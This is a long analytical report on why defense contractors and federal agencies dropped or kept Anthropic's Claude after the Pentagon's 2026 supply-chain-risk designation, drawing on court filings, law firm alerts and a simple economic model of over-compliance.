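Private promises can also outlast the government action that led to them. Judge Lin's March injunction blocked the Section 3252 designation, but it did not release a supplier that had promised its customer not to use Claude, unless that promise depended on the designation.

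Certificates can also overstate how much suppliers change their behavior. Under the terms of Chase Corporation (2025), a maker of protective materials, a supplier certifies certain things simply by accepting or performing an order, including that it has assessed its own cybersecurity within the last three years. If a prime added a statement about Claude to terms like these, many suppliers would certify without reading it that they did not use Claude, and some would go on using it.

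### Why primes pass down clauses that do not apply

Prime contractors' published terms often contain clauses that have little to do with the order they cover. Textron Systems, a defense manufacturer, posted a list of clauses for a prime contract whose number dates it to fiscal year 2021. The list includes reporting under the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the 2009 stimulus law. A supplier rider from TE Connectivity, which makes connectors and sensors, lists the FASCSA clause next to representations about Chinese telecommunications equipment that the government asks its own bidders to make.

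Some primes do sort their clauses. The furniture maker Allsteel's *List of Mandatory Flow Down FAR Clauses* passes on 52.204-30 without the quarterly website check, which the clause excludes from flow-down. Others list extra clauses but note that some may not apply. Nidec, a maker of electric motors, acknowledges in its terms that the nature of the work may make some listed clauses inapplicable to a particular order. Textron marks the stimulus clause as applying only to contracts with stimulus money. A surplus clause may then have no legal effect, but the supplier still has to work that out. These few templates show how excess flow-down happens, but not how often.

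In 2026, GovCWiki, an unofficial reference site, still had an outdated version of DFARS 252.239-7018. It contained the old flow-down paragraph, which requires contractors to include the clause in all subcontracts for "any information technology". The department deleted that requirement in 2015, but a purchasing manager who relied on the GovCWiki copy would still pass it down.

Cost is much of the reason primes attach the same list of clauses to every order. A prime may have thousands of suppliers, and matching clauses to each order takes someone who understands both the regulations and the work. Leaving out a mandatory clause also puts the prime in breach of its own contract, while including an unnecessary one costs it almost nothing. The supplier bears the cost of the extra clause, and small suppliers often accept it because they cannot afford to argue with a large customer.

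The prime is also responsible to the government for what its suppliers do. The FASCSA clause requires it to report prohibited products it learns about from any tier, but it only has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already has and does not have to conduct an audit. A prime that sends a questionnaire to all its suppliers does more than the clause requires, and may create more work for itself because a supplier's answer can trigger the duty to report.

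Primes that must sign their own certificate still have a good reason to ask suppliers whether they use the vendor. The False Claims Act punishes firms that knowingly make false claims for federal money, and a prime that certified non-use without checking could face accusations under it. Signed statements from suppliers help the prime show that it acted in good faith. Broad statements help most because they cover whatever version of the question a contracting officer later asks.

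The 2015 rule gave primes two further reasons to act early. The department wrote that it did not intend to provide price adjustments or other remedies if it had to exclude a source, so a prime that loses a supplier mid-contract may have to pay for the replacement itself. The department also made supply chain risk a factor in evaluating bids for covered systems, so a questionable supplier can hurt a prime's chances of winning.

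One commenter on that rule had predicted that primes would exclude new or small businesses to improve their ratings. The department replied, correctly, that the rule did not require contractors to deploy additional protections, but the commenter was worried about what primes would choose to do.

### What contractors said about the demands in 2026

The fullest account of how the demands arrived comes from an interested party, the Industry Trade Associations (2026). These four groups, which represent technology companies, filed a brief in June asking Judge Lin to rule for Anthropic. The March memo gave contractors up to 180 days to confirm compliance, but the associations told the court that their members had to start complying "within days or weeks" because contracting officers could now demand a statement under each contract.

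According to the associations, a contractor first had to find every point at which Claude touched its defense work, though it could not always tell whether Claude had helped write a given piece of software. It then had to design a replacement and certify, contract by contract, that the change was complete. Some members had found no adequate substitute for certain uses. For some members, replacing Claude would take at least six months of development and training, about as long as the memo allowed.

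The brief doesn't name any company that received such a demand or give the number of demands. It also describes a demand to begin within weeks, which is less severe than a demand to finish within weeks. The associations had a strong incentive to present the burden as heavy, because they were arguing that the designation harmed the whole industry.

Their legal explanation is weaker than their description of events. In April, when they were challenging the Section 4713 determination, they attributed the demands for early statements to FAR 52.204-30. In June, when the case was about Section 3252, they attributed the same demands to DFARS 252.239-7018. Neither clause requires a contractor to certify that it does not use Claude. The demands more likely came from the memo, which ordered contracting officers to notify contractors within 30 days and obtain written confirmation.

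Other evidence supports the general picture. General Atomics wrote to its suppliers in April, soon after the 30 days ran out. Mayer Brown reported in July that requests to identify, remove and certify non-use of Anthropic products were "arriving quickly and from multiple directions at once", from both agencies and primes. The firm sells advice to worried contractors, but it was describing the requests they received, not arguing a case in court. Its account also suggests that the demands came in waves, since it said the department was only then moving to enforce the designation.

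ACT, also supporting Anthropic, described the problem for small software firms at the bottom of the chain. These firms rarely have legal departments that can interpret conflicting government statements, and ACT feared that customers would "assume the worst" to protect their own contracts. It expected some firms to keep separate development processes with different AI models, so that they would not use Claude on products for certain customers.

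Another of its examples was a defense contractor's developer who relies on more than 800 open-source packages. The volunteers who maintain those packages may have used Claude Code, and they have no contract with anyone in the chain. If a certificate covers how every component was made, the developer cannot honestly sign it, even if the contractor itself does not use Claude.

A subcontractor in this position has no direct way to ask the department for relief. The memo prohibited waivers and let only the chief information officer grant temporary exemptions, in rare cases. A part of the department had to request the exemption and submit a plan to limit the risk. A firm three tiers down would first have to persuade its customer, then the prime, and then the office that runs the program.

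## Why would a contractor do more than the law requires?

A subcontractor may drop Claude everywhere because its customer's form accepts no other answer. Firms that face no such demand can obey the narrow rule by keeping Claude out of their defense contracts, while still using it in the rest of the business. But dropping it everywhere can be the better decision, even if their lawyers are sure the law doesn't require it.

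### The decision in numbers

Suppose a firm has already taken Claude out of its defense work and is deciding about everything else. Three amounts matter:

- V is what the firm gains each year by using Claude outside defense work instead of the next best product.
- S is what it pays each year to keep the two uses apart, for example through separate accounts and audits.
- L is what it would lose in defense business if the government punished it for keeping Claude.

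Let p be the firm's estimate of the chance of that punishment in a given year. If it keeps using Claude outside defense work, it can expect to gain V − S − pL. If it drops Claude, it gains nothing and, we can assume, risks nothing. So it does better to drop Claude when p is greater than (V − S) / L.

A hypothetical weapons maker gains $2 million a year from using Claude in its civilian business, pays $0.8 million to keep that use separate from its military work, and could lose $400 million if punished. Its net gain of $1.2 million is 0.3 percent of the possible loss, so it drops Claude if it thinks the chance of punishment is above about 0.3 percent. A hypothetical cloud platform that resells Claude to thousands of customers might gain $2 billion, pay almost nothing for separation because its military cloud is already separate, and risk losing $4 billion. It keeps Claude unless it thinks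 punishment is more likely than not.

| Invented firm | V | S | L | Drops Claude if the chance of punishment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons maker | $2 million | $0.8 million | $400 million | 0.3% |
| Weapons maker with access to a rival model nearly as good | $1 million | $0.8 million | $400 million | 0.05% |
| Weapons maker whose divisions share code | $2 million | $2.2 million | $400 million | Drops it even at zero |
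| Office software firm with a small Army contract | $2 million | $0.8 million | $6 million | 20% |
| Cloud platform that resells Claude | $2 billion | Near zero | $4 billion | 50% |

The weapons maker's decision depends mostly on L. Even if Claude were worth twice as much to the firm, the threshold would be only 0.8 percent. But L should count lost profit rather than revenue, because a firm that loses a contract also stops paying for the work. If the $400 million were revenue and the firm kept a tenth of it as profit, the threshold would be 3 percent.

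Nobody outside a firm can observe its p, so the formula is better at ranking firms than at predicting what any one of them will do. It suggests that firms with a lot of defense business and little use for Claude outside that business will leave first, and firms that make money by selling Claude will stay. A subcontractor's punishment would probably come from the prime contractor, where a purchasing manager can drop a small supplier without any legal procedure, so the subcontractor's p may be much higher.

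### What vague rules do to careful firms

Richard Craswell and John Calfee worked out how vague rules affect firms in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), gives the mathematics.

In their model, a firm chooses the level x of an activity that brings it a benefit B(x) but causes others harm H(x), such as running trains that throw sparks onto farmers' fields. A court will later decide the highest level that was allowed, and the firm doesn't know what that limit will be. F(x) is the chance that the limit is below x, in which case the firm must pay for all the harm. The firm's expected gain is therefore B(x) − F(x)H(x).

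Calfee and Craswell then considered x*, the level that is best for society as a whole. At that level, the firm's expected gain from going slightly further is

[1 − F(x*)] H′(x*) − F′(x*) H(x*)

where H′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise. The first part is extra harm that the firm expects not to pay for, since it may escape liability, and this tempts it to go too far. The second part is the cost of a higher chance of paying for all the harm, including harm it would have caused anyway, and this makes it hold back. The firm over-complies when the second part is larger.

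Liability can lead a firm to refuse a step worth more to it than the extra harm, or to take one worth less. In a made-up example, one more step would raise the harm from $10 million to $10.5 million. If the step also raised the chance of liability from 20 to 30 percent, the firm's expected bill would rise by $1.15 million, so it would refuse the step even if it were worth $1 million to the firm. If the chance rose only to 21 percent, the expected bill would rise by about $0.2 million, and the firm would take the step even if it were worth only $0.3 million.

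Firms over-comply with a vague law only if extra caution noticeably lowers their chance of punishment and the penalty for a slight breach is large. Calfee and Craswell found that firms would never over-comply if they paid only for the harm beyond the legal limit, because a slight breach would then cost almost nothing.

A lost contract is a very different penalty because a firm whose contract isn't renewed loses the same amount of work whether it used Claude for one advertisement or for all its civilian engineering. The closest case in the working paper is a fixed fine. The fine that leads a firm to the right choice equals the extra harm divided by the extra chance of liability. In the first example, that is $0.5 million divided by 10 percent, or $5 million. A firm that could lose $400 million would hold back much more than it should. Calfee and Craswell also showed that risk aversion strengthens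 this effect, which fits a small contractor that one lost contract could bankrupt.

A firm has little reason to do more than the law requires if it thinks nobody will check, or that officials will punish whomever they like regardless of what firms do. Dropping Claude then does little to protect it, and some firms may even keep using Claude in forbidden work. Regulators with limited resources may also pursue only the worst violations, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) suggested, in which case a firm with a minor civilian use of Claude would have little to fear.

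Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objected that Calfee and Craswell compared behavior with a social optimum that nobody knows for most real rules. He measured compliance by the chance that the authorities would judge a firm's position lawful. In his simulations, vaguer rules generally led to less compliance. If he is right, the vagueness of the Hegseth post is not enough to explain why contractors over-complied, and the main reason must be the size of the possible loss.

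### What the punishment could be

A contractor that is paid after falsely certifying that it doesn't use Claude could face a claim under the False Claims Act, which the legal directory Best Lawyers discussed in an article on cybersecurity rules. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf and keep a share. On a hypothetical $10 million contract, the liability could reach $30 million if a court treated the whole price as the loss. The government would have to show that the contractor acted at least recklessly and that the false certification mattered to the decision to pay.

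Contractors had recently seen the administration use this threat. A 2025 executive order required them to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programs and invoked the False Claims Act to signal that they risked heavy financial liability, according to Blank Rome's *Living With the EO 14173 Certification Requirement for Federal Contractors* (2026). The Justice Department then set up an initiative to pursue claims under that act. In the Anthropic case, many of the questionnaires cited a different law, the False Statements Act, according to Mayer Brown. That law makes it a crime to knowingly lie on a federal matter, so the person who signs may also worry about prosecution.

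The threat leads to over-compliance only when the statement covers the whole company and not just its defense work. Mayer Brown described forms from prime contractors that asked subcontractors either to certify, after an audit of their internal systems and vendors, that no Anthropic products remained, or to attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. Neither option fits a firm that lawfully uses Claude in its civilian business. The firm can answer in its own words, as Mayer Brown advised, but the prime contractor may not accept the answer.

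The government can also debar a contractor, normally for up to three years, or suspend it during an investigation. L would then include the firm's civilian agency contracts as well as its defense contracts. But using Claude outside defense work is neither fraud nor a serious breach of contract, so the government is unlikely to debar or suspend a firm that has signed nothing false.

Contractors have the least protection against losing future work. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, a March 2 alert for the law firm Willkie, that Hegseth's ban appeared to exceed the statute but "could be enforced informally". They also could not rule out that the department would threaten to designate other companies that kept dealing with Anthropic.

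Officials can enforce a blacklist informally by not renewing a contract, which requires no stated reason. In a competition, they must follow the published criteria and a losing bidder can protest, but ratings for risk or past performance leave room for judgment. When the department buys covered systems, it can also consider non-public information about a bidder's supply chain, including intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). A bidder may never learn that its link to Anthropic counted against it.

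Punishing suppliers also hurts the department. It cannot easily drop the only maker of a missile, so a large prime contractor with no rival has less to fear than a software consultancy that the department could replace in a month.

Some firms were guarding against a possible wider rule. Soon after the post, Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* warned that officials might tell contractors to cut ties with Anthropic even in commercial work. Venable compared the post with Part B of Section 889, the 2018 law against Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which barred contractors from using certain equipment even in their non-federal work. It noted that Congress had explicitly authorized that ban but not one on Anthropic. Still, contractors knew from their experience with Section 889 that a company-wide ban was possible.

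In June, more than three months after the post, the Industry Trade Associations told the district court that their members still did not know whether the ban on commercial activity was coming. They asked whether it would cover code Claude wrote in products already on sale to commercial customers, and whether a cloud platform could still host Claude for customers with no government connection.

### What the lawyers advised

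Few law firms told contractors to drop Claude. In early March, Goodwin (2026) saw no legal reason to abandon internal use and advised companies to "resist the urge" to make immediate changes because of media reports, but it also suggested that they assess their long-term risk tolerance. Willkie told contractors to review their government-facing uses immediately and prepare alternatives. McCarter & English's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* warned that overreacting to a designation that a court soon cancels is as damaging as underreacting to one that survives.

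Most of these firms told contractors to inventory their uses of Claude. An inventory can lead to over-compliance, because it turns a vague worry into a list of uses that executives have to decide about. But it also makes separation cheaper, because finding the uses is a large part of S and the contractor pays most of that cost only once. A contractor that has finished its inventory therefore has less reason to drop Claude than one that has just started.

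Lawyers also have reasons to be cautious. They may lose a client if they fail to warn about a punishment, but if they warn too much, the client loses some productivity and nobody is likely to trace the loss to their advice.

Raskolnikov expected legal advice on a vague rule to become less cautious over time, because lawyers settle on a common reading and clients press them to accept cheaper ways of complying. A regulator can stop this by clarifying the rule or by repeating that it is unclear.

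Advice on Anthropic followed this pattern only until the fall. In July, Mayer Brown told contractors not to certify more than they had checked, and to ask for the legal basis of any demand for company-wide action before doing anything irreversible. In August, National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) recommended a contingency plan but said this did not necessarily mean abandoning Anthropic. After the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

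### Why AI is hard to keep apart

A contractor that must remove one brand of router can find each router and unplug it. Claude's output is harder to remove because it is mostly text, which engineers edit, copy and merge with their own work. The Industry Trade Associations told the court that contractors cannot cleanly extract code written by Claude once they have built it into a product. Some of the associations' members also use Claude to test the security and performance of their products, or to look for vulnerabilities. These tests may leave nothing in the product, so inspecting it cannot show whether Claude was used.

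Suppose the weapons maker's civil aircraft division writes a navigation library with Claude, and the missile division later reuses it. A defense product now contains Claude's work, although nobody on the missile program used Claude. To prevent this, the firm needs separate code repositories, records of which tool wrote what, and rules about reusing code across divisions. It also has to check its outside software because, according to the National Law Review article, some business units may rely on Claude through cloud services without knowing it.

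These costs could raise S from $0.8 million to $2.2 million, as in the third row of the table. Keeping the uses apart would then cost more than Claude is worth to the firm, so it would drop Claude even if it saw no chance of punishment. The designation would still be the cause, because the firm would otherwise have no need to separate anything. But a promise from the department not to punish civilian use would not change the firm's decision.

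Code that Claude has already written stays in a contractor's products whether or not the firm bans Claude company-wide, so old code doesn't favor either choice. A company-wide ban does help with new code, because the firm can name a date after which nobody used Claude. That is easier to prove than that two groups of engineers, one allowed to use Claude and one not, never shared a file.

### Reasons to keep Claude

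The simple formula leaves out the cost of switching. If replacing Claude in the civilian business costs C a year, spread over several years, the firm drops Claude only when p is greater than (V − S + C) / L. If C is $2 million, the weapons maker's threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, which hardly matters. The office software firm's threshold rises from 20 to 53 percent, which could easily change its decision.

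The cost of dropping Claude depends on how a firm uses it. Many commercial platforms offer Claude as one of several models, and some may let customers switch fairly easily. A firm that has built its own software around Claude may have to redo its testing and retrain its staff. Hegseth told Anthropic at their February meeting that the department had many other vendors to choose from, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Contractors could turn to those vendors too, though the trade associations' members had not always found a substitute.

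Some small contractors need AI tools to keep their defense work. The department requires many suppliers to obtain a cybersecurity certification, and the second level involves a lot of documentation. McCarter & English argued that AI tools had made certification affordable for many small firms, and that losing the tools could make it uneconomic. Such a firm would risk its defense revenue by dropping Claude. McCarter & English also warned that removing Claude too quickly from systems that hold sensitive government information could make those systems less secure.

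Contractors also have a financial reason to wait for instructions. When the government changes how a contractor must do its work, the contractor can ask it to pay the extra cost, even without a formal contract amendment. McCarter & English advised contractors to get the government's instructions in writing and tie each cost to a specific contract. A contractor that drops Claude on its own initiative, or removes it from civilian work, would have a weak claim for reimbursement.

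Waiting can also save a contractor the cost of switching. Judge Lin blocked the ban less than a month after Hegseth announced it in his post. By then, a firm that removed Claude from its civilian business in the first week had already paid to switch.

Staff resistance may also matter, but the evidence is thin. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin that the government's actions could chill professional debate. This suggests strong feelings among AI engineers, but it doesn't show that engineers at defense contractors resisted giving up Claude. If an engineer quietly kept using Claude on a personal account, that could make the employer's company-wide certificate false.

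### Other explanations

Ordinary caution about a supplier in trouble may have led some firms to leave. In his post, Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. Any company that planned to depend on Claude for years had reason to wonder whether Anthropic could keep serving it, even if the company had nothing to fear from the government. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and the district court listed both doubt about Anthropic and fear of the repercussions of associating with it among their concerns. Customers who doubted Anthropic would naturally add a second supplier, while those who feared repercussions had a reason to leave Anthropic altogether.

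A firm may also drop Claude for political reasons, even if it faces no risk of punishment. Its executives may agree with Hegseth that a vendor should not restrict the military, or may hope to win favor with the administration. Managers may also overestimate the risk of rare disasters, an explanation that researchers have tested on sanctions enforcement.

These explanations lead to different patterns. If fear of punishment drove the exits, they should be most common among firms with a lot of defense revenue and slow down when the legal threat weakens. Ordinary caution should also affect firms with no government work, and lead them to add suppliers more often than to leave. Political alignment should show up in public announcements and change little after court rulings.

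It is hard to infer contractors' motives from how they responded to the March injunction, because the injunction left the Section 4713 designation in force. A contractor that kept cutting ties in April could have been politically motivated, or could have thought it was still at risk.

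## What did contractors and customers do after the designation?

On Wednesday, February 25, 2026, two days before the Hegseth post, the Defense Department asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. Axios' *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Boeing's defense division had no active contracts with Anthropic. Lockheed confirmed that the department had asked about its exposure ahead of "a potential supply chain risk declaration". The department planned to question all the other traditional prime contractors.

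Axios reported no cuts at either company. It noted that asking suppliers to assess their reliance on Claude is very different from making them drop it, and that the request might be a tactic to make Anthropic give in. But the companies had good reason to think the department was serious, because a senior defense official had said earlier that week that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand".

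Boeing's answer shows how easy it is to miscount over-compliance. A Boeing executive said the company had once sought a partnership with Anthropic, but that Anthropic was "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry" and the two could not agree. A count of defense contractors without Claude in the spring would therefore include a Boeing division that the designation had not affected. The spokesperson's answer also covered only one division and direct contracts. That division could still have been using Claude inside another company's software, and the rest of Boeing could have been using it too.

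### The first week

Kindo stopped writing code with Claude within hours of the post, while other startups told Upstarts they would wait for formal guidance. The largest reported group of exits came a few days later. Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of J2 Ventures, which invests in defense startups, told CNBC that ten of its companies that work with the department had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it. McNamee relayed his remarks in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* around March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice.

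The ten companies changed their products before the March memo instructed officials to write the ban into contracts. Harstrick explained that most of them had large defense contracts and were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements".

However, they seem to have been strict only about their defense work. Harstrick did not say that they had dropped Claude in their offices or for other customers. His account is secondhand, and an investor may not know which tools the staff of ten companies use. He did not name the companies or say how many of the uses involved national security systems, and some of the replacements were still under way. McNamee added that a number of unnamed defense technology companies had told employees to stop using Claude, which could mean a wider ban.

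Kindo had a weaker link to the military than the J2 companies, but it may have cut its use of Claude more, probably because it sells a software platform to customers both with and without defense work. Code that its engineers write with Claude would reach all of them, so Kindo could not limit the change to defense uses without maintaining two versions.

*Lockheed Pledges To Ax Anthropic's Claude AI After Trump Ban* (Haider, 2026) reported that Lockheed promised on March 3 to "follow the president's and the Department of Defense's direction", and described this as a pledge to remove Claude from the company's operations. Lockheed's own statement was vaguer. It did not say where the company used Claude, when it would stop, or whether it would keep Claude for work unrelated to defense. President Trump's order was addressed to federal agencies and did not apply to contractors, so the only public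 direction to Lockheed at that point was the Hegseth post. Following the post literally would have meant ending all business with Anthropic.

O'Brien and Toropin also reported that Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" from its promise because it did not depend on a single AI vendor for any part of its work. Lockheed therefore resembles the hypothetical weapons maker, which drops Claude even if it thinks punishment is unlikely.

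Press coverage that week overstated the evidence that contractors were dropping Claude. Reuters' *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026) reported that lawyers expected contractors to remove Claude even though the ban might fail in court. One of them, Franklin Turner of McCarter & English, said that companies with significant government business were "likely already taking steps to cleanse their supply chains", according to his full remark, which his firm reprinted under the same title. Haider dropped the word "likely" and reported that firms were already doing so. Turner's prediction was reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what any firm did.

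Turner also said that "the threat is the point", whatever the legal justification. Meanwhile, his firm was telling contractors not to panic. A lawyer can consistently think a threat will work on most companies and advise clients to resist it.

### Companies that kept Claude

Within a few days, Microsoft took the opposite position from Lockheed, saying its lawyers believed it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects. Google also said it would continue its non-defense work with Anthropic and keep Claude available on Google Cloud, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). Both statements contradicted Hegseth, who had said, according to ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, that a designation would require government contractors to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of their business.

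The difference arises partly because Microsoft and Google, like the hypothetical cloud platform, make money from Claude by selling access to it or building products with it.

Timing also matters, because Lockheed spoke on March 3, when contractors had only the social media post and Trump's order to go on. Anthropic received its designation letters on March 4, and Amodei said the next day that they covered only Claude's use as a "direct part of" contracts with the department. Microsoft's lawyers therefore had a formal designation to interpret, which Lockheed did not. Lockheed might have given a narrower answer three days later, and its vague wording left it free to do so.

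Microsoft, Google and the ten J2 companies all separated defense work from their other work. Microsoft and Google announced that they would keep Claude for non-defense work, and the J2 companies had stopped using it for defense work. Their statements suggest that companies came to a fairly common reading of the designation within a week, and that this reading was much narrower than the post.

Technology companies also objected through a trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, which wrote a letter expressing concern about the designation, ARY News reported on March 5. Objecting this way is less risky for a company than objecting alone, which may be one reason the public record contains so few individual refusals.

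### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies cut ties fastest, in response to Trump's order rather than the designation. Agencies began acting on the evening of February 27. Judge Lin listed their actions in her August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, using emails and alerts that the government filed.

| Date | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| From February 27 | General Services Administration | Suspended all Claude models on USAi, its AI platform for other agencies |
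| From February 27 | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude immediately |
| From February 27 | Federal Housing Finance Agency | Its director announced on X that it was ending all use |
| From February 27 | State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor |
| From February 27 | Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable its enterprise version of Claude |
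| February 28 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model |
| March 2 | Treasury | Announced the end of all use and removed the models by the end of the week |
| Week of March 2 | Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to take Claude off its website so that nobody could use it |
| Week of March 2 | National Nuclear Security Administration | Told teams to pause work that used Claude |
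| March 3 | Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until it received further guidance |
| Early March | Homeland Security, Commerce | Ordered firewall blocks (Homeland Security) and removed Anthropic's products (Commerce) |

NASA also ended at least some of its access, and the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Anthropic it was shutting Claude down. Some of the agencies that Anthropic sued, however, took no relevant action or only interim measures, and Lin ruled in their favor on the claim about cutting ties.

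Many of these agencies moved faster than Trump's order may have required. He wanted an immediate stop but allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that were using Anthropic's products "at various levels". A civilian agency that relied on Claude could have argued that it qualified. On March 2, Health and Human Services was still asking employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it had committed to switching Claude off before it knew what would stop working.

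Two agencies extended the cutoff to companies that worked for them. The State Department's internal instruction was to "strip them out as a sub", which would require a prime contractor to replace Anthropic as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude, and it sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The pause halted entire projects, though removing Claude would have been enough to end their use of Anthropic's technology.

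Hegseth's determinations covered only his own department's purchases, so they did not support these instructions. But a company that its customer instructed this way had little choice, so it wasn't over-complying if it dropped Claude from that project, even though the cutoff went further than the designation.

The Anthropic partner that switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration contract is a harder case. The FDA is part of Health and Human Services, which had already announced that it would disable Claude, so the partner could expect its customer to object. Lin did not mention any FDA instruction to the partner. She described the switch as being for that contract, so the partner may have kept Claude for its other customers.

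### Inside the Defense Department

The Defense Department was slower to give up Claude than many of these agencies. US Central Command reportedly used Claude in air strikes on Iran hours after the ban, according to Haider. The military also kept using it in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for choosing and ranking targets, while it waited for a replacement. The Hegseth post allowed this by keeping Anthropic's services available to the department for up to six months, until late August, but it gave contractors no similar transition. Read literally, it required contractors, including uniform makers, to stop using Claude that night.

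By mid-March, orders to stop using Claude were reaching staff across the Pentagon. One official told Air Force Times (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026) that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but considered the change wasteful. Staff sometimes searched large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job Claude had done before. Many had also used Claude Code to write software.

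Many contractors probably acted for a reason similar to the official's. Employees who think this way may stop using the vendor's products well before the deadline, even if the department would be better off using the whole 180 days.

Saunders, an AI specialist who had helped the military adopt chatbots, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the March memo gave officials to remove Anthropic's products. A contractor whose product went through the same certification would therefore have had good reason to start replacing Claude at once, even if its lawyers expected the ban to fail.

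### Anthropic's evidence about its customers

Most of what is known about other businesses comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic's executives about their customers' reactions. Lin relied on these declarations in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on March 26. Anthropic filed the main declarations on March 9 with its request for an injunction, so they cover only the first ten days after the post.

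The inquiries from more than a hundred business customers were not exits, and a careful customer would probably ask questions whether or not it planned to leave. The other reactions were more costly for Anthropic:

- Three customers that were government contractors ended their contracts with Anthropic, or received instructions from agencies to do so.
- Three deals worth more than $180 million in total fell apart when they were close to signing.
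- Potential partners demanded extra protection, such as a right to cancel the contract on their own.
- Some customers asked to shorten their contracts or reduced the amounts, and some of them cited the government's actions.
- Other customers switched to competing AI models.

The three failed deals were together worth almost as much as Anthropic's agreement with the department. They fell through shortly before signing, which suggests that the government's actions had an effect, because buyers at that stage have usually settled on a product and a price. But Lin did not identify the buyers, and some large deals fail at the last minute for ordinary reasons. She also wrote that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had been "delayed from closing", and some of those could still have closed later.

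Demanding a cancellation right is a much milder response than walking away. The buyer still intends to use Claude but wants to be able to leave cheaply if the ban widens or Anthropic gets into financial trouble. Anthropic loses no immediate sale, but its future revenue becomes less certain. Cutting a contract in half falls between the two, because the customer may be adding a second supplier or preparing to leave.

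Executives also reported that many large customers thought it was not worth "publicly doing business with Anthropic over competitors". The word "publicly" suggests that some of them feared attention more than any contract rule. ARY News reported a similar worry among investors, who thought customers might stay away to avoid being in "the administration's crosshairs". A customer with this fear could keep using Claude quietly and refuse only to appear in a press release, so its use of Claude would not fall.

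Lin called this evidence concrete and non-speculative, and the government did not dispute that defense contractors had begun to reassess their reliance on Anthropic. The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic was losing business, but it doesn't show what share of its customers left. Anthropic had to show that it was suffering harm that a later judgment could not repair, so its executives had reason to collect the worst cases but not to count the customers that stayed or mention new ones. Before the ban, Axios had suggested that Anthropic might appeal to some buyers because it stood its ground.

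Lin's account names none of the customers, so it is impossible to check whether any of them had defense contracts and could therefore have had a legal reason to act. The reasons customers gave for leaving may also not be the real ones. A firm that had already decided to switch to a cheaper model might blame the government, and one that feared the government might say it was reviewing its budget.

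### Which reactions did the law require?

On March 24, the government's lawyers agreed before Lin that the post's ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced such a ban, the government's lawyer answered, "I don't know." The department did not intend to end any company's contract because of business with Anthropic that was separate from the company's defense work. The lawyers also agreed that the designation would not prohibit a contractor from using Claude Code, under a general license, to write software for a national security system.

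These answers are a useful benchmark because they came from the side that had imposed the restrictions. But the lawyers had a reason to describe the ban narrowly, since a judge has less reason to block an order that forbids little. Their answers on Claude Code concerned the Section 3252 designation, not the broader Section 4713. They also fit poorly with the March memo's rule for all defense contracts.

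The table below sorts the reported reactions using that standard and the text of the two statutes. An action counts as required if a company had to take it because of the designation or its customer's instructions.

| When | Who | Reaction | Group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Kindo | Stopped writing code with Claude | No defense contracts of its own | Over-compliant |
| From February 27 | State Department prime contractors | Their customer wanted Anthropic removed as a subcontractor | Civilian agency contractors | Required by the customer once it told them, but not by the designation |
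| March 3 | Lockheed Martin | Promised to follow the government's direction | Defense contractor | Unclear, because it did not say which uses would end |
| About March 4 | Ten J2 Ventures companies | Dropped Claude for defense work | Defense contractors | Unclear: earlier than required, but partly within the law's scope |
| By March 6 | Microsoft and Google | Kept Claude outside defense work | Defense contractors with other business | Not over-compliant |
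| By March 9 | Partner serving the FDA | Switched models for that contract | Civilian agency contractor | Unclear, because the FDA may have asked for it |
| By March 9 | Three government contractors | Ended their contracts, or agencies told them to | Unknown | Unclear |
| By March 9 | Buyers in the three failed deals | Withdrew shortly before signing | Unknown | Unclear, but over-compliant if they feared the government and wanted Claude for ordinary business |
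| By March 9 | Customers that cut or shortened contracts | Some cited the government's actions | Unknown | Over-compliant if they cited those actions and did no government work |

Kindo is the only named company that clearly went further than the designation required, and that judgment assumes its customers' defense contracts are irrelevant. There is no equally clear case of a named contractor removing Claude from a covered system because the designation required it. Nearly all the money is in the uncertain cases, most of which would be easy to classify if the customers' names and intended uses were public.

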